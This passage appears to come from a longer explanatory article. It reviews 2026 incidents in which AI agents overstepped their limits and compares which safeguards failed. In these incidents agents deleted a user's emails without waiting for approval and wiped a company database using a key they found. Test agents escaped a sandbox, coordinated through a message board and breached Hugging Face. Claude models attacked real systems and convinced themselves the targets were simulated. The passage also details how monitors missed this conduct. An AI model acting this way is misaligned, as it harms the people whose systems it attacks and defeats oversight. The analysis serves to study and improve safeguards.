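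The shop can make its decision without knowing that overall share. If it already uses the newer model, the question is whether 3 more points are worth the extra cost of the planner and verifier. It should decide separately whether to keep the guardrails, based on how many harmful payments they stop and how many legitimate ones they block.

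## Which safeguards failed in recent incidents

A test with a few thousand simulated tickets will probably miss the rarest and most serious failures, so designers also study failures in real systems. Four incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

In February, an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (TechBriefly, 2026). In April, a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating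 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January.

| | Yue's email | PocketOS database | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was told | Suggest deletions, then wait for approval | Do a routine task on a test copy of the system, under written safety rules | Retrieve a hidden text by exploiting a given flaw in one program | Retrieve a hidden text from a fictional target, with no internet access |
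| What it was able to do | Delete emails | Delete the live database, with a key it found | Reach a software service that all the agents shared and that had internet access | Reach the open internet |
| What was absent or failed | The approval rule was only an instruction | The key's permissions were too wide, and the backups were on the same volume | The sandbox had a way out, and the usual monitors were off | The network isolation was wrongly configured, and no monitor could step in |
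| What stopped it | Yue ended the programs on her computer | Nothing | Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the tests days later | One model stopped itself, and a package registry removed another's malicious upload |
| What followed | The agent promised not to do it again | PocketOS rebuilt what data it could by hand | Compulsory monitoring and stronger isolation | A monitor that blocks actions, and checks before each test |

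Yue needed a check that nobody had built, while Anthropic needed to test a barrier that it thought was already there. People often conclude that enforcement outside the model would have prevented such incidents, but that conclusion doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

### The approval rule in Yue's inbox

Yue told the agent, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent started deleting emails when she connected her main one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that the larger inbox had triggered context compaction. That would fit the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. Another user blamed instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, but said she might have missed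 something.

Code that held every deletion for Yue's approval would have protected the emails under either explanation. She had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need delete access. This case therefore supports external enforcement most clearly.

Yue also couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but a later summary could omit that promise.

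### The key to the PocketOS database

Most of what is known about the PocketOS case comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6.

According to bubbles.town, a blog that retells Crane's account, the agent ran into a login problem while working on the test copy. To fix it by deleting a storage volume, the agent searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. The key was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway, the company's cloud provider, also accepted it for deleting live data. One call deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

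When questioned afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list suggests that PocketOS had relevant instructions, but it doesn't show why the agent ignored them, because the model wrote it after the fact.

External enforcement would have helped here too, but only in the right place. A harness that checked only the tools PocketOS meant the agent to use could have missed a key that the agent found for itself. Railway could have refused the call if the key had covered only domains. A confirmation step would have helped only if a person had to answer it, since an agent can confirm its own request. Separate backups would have made the deletion far less serious, though they would not have prevented it.

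TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model's decision. He had lost data and had reason to criticise his suppliers, but his point doesn't depend on how often a model makes this mistake. The refund shop would run the same risk if it left a permanent payment key in a file its agent could read.

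### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI had already put limits outside the model by running the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. But every sandbox could reach a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to exchange messages and access the internet.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack.

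External enforcement would have prevented this only in the sense that a better sandbox would have contained the agents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox it used. It is more useful to ask what else could have stopped the agents once the sandbox failed.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this behaviour.

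An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. The people who led that response did not know about the board or its significance, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

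Hugging Face's own security helped end the attack on the company. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach, relaying Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents' access ended on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

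OpenAI also measured how much the missing parts of the harness mattered, using a test it built after the incident. The same model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, and the largest reduction was by a factor of more than 100. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt's instructions from that of the rest of the harness.

### Tasks with no safe way to stop

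The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to exit such tasks among the causes of the incident.

In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The refund agent, by contrast, can pass an unusual ticket to a clerk. Such an exit doesn't block any action, but it gives an agent with an impossible task something harmless to do.

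### The open network in Anthropic's tests

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. That statement described the environment rather than instructing Claude to stay offline. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now tells outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the network is open by mistake, though it can't stop the model from connecting.

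Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended. That is probably right, since Claude reached the internet through an open connection and did not have to break out. External enforcement would therefore have worked if someone had made sure it was switched on.

The same remedy would not cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A test that needs the internet has to limit which systems the agent may reach and what it may do there.

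The models differed in how they reacted to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
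- An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it retracted much of that assessment. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task, and were willing to risk harm to complete it.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5 percent of attempts. A single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of how the model will generally behave.

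Anthropic therefore also tested its models in 150 simulated runs of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Changing the model clearly helped, but a closed network was still needed. The percentages may not apply outside the test, because the simulation was designed to provoke harmful behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it wasn't real.

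### Which monitors would have noticed

Anthropic also ran existing safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The table compares the action judge from Claude Code's auto mode with an offline monitor, which reads records after the event and so can't block anything.

| Incident | Actions the auto mode judge would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have caught it? |
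|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes; it flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which misled the offline monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions. This supports the design of auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from its judge.

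Auto mode did badly on the research model for a different reason. It had instructions not to block intended security exercises, and Anthropic suspects that this attack looked much like an ordinary exercise. To tell the difference, the judge would have needed to know which systems belonged to the exercise.

A third safeguard, the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents. Testers switch these classifiers off because they would also block the exercises, so Anthropic could have used them to prevent the incidents only by giving up the tests.

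### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored during all training and evaluation with tools. Severe alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough for an attack that developed over several days, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

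It has also added network barriers, so that one compromised service should no longer give agents access to the internet. In training, it now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that this kind of classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the July incidents, though it built the classifier after studying those incidents.

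Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check the network settings before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Every prompt should state which systems the model may access, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond them. These new rules address what went wrong in July fairly directly. The shop could run a similar, smaller check by sending its agent a forbidden refund request each morning, with payment disabled, to confirm that the limit still works.

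### What incidents cannot show

Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That failure rate is unreliable because the search missed the January run, which was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic didn't know came from runs with internet access. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but that collection included many kinds of work besides security tests. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a very low rate, mostly because few of the agents had been asked to attack anything.

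Incidents also can't show how often safeguards work. If a rule stops a forbidden payment, there is no incident to report. A run may also end without harm because the agent never tried anything that a safeguard had to stop. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and most never joined the message board. Some of those that found it refused to take part. We can't tell from these counts how many agents the sandbox held back, how many lacked the skill to get out and how many chose not to try.

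We also can't treat each harmful run as separate evidence. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and influenced one another. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests from the same outside supplier, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly notes that the two July disclosures, made within nine days, don't establish an industry pattern.

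The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outside parties.

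Most claims about which safeguard would have worked come from the company whose safeguards failed. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says these agents are often unreliable. The review did not cover OpenAI's planned changes. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and a wider range of transcripts.

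Two later METR publications about Anthropic dealt with other questions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's own account of its risks in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's November report covered the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.
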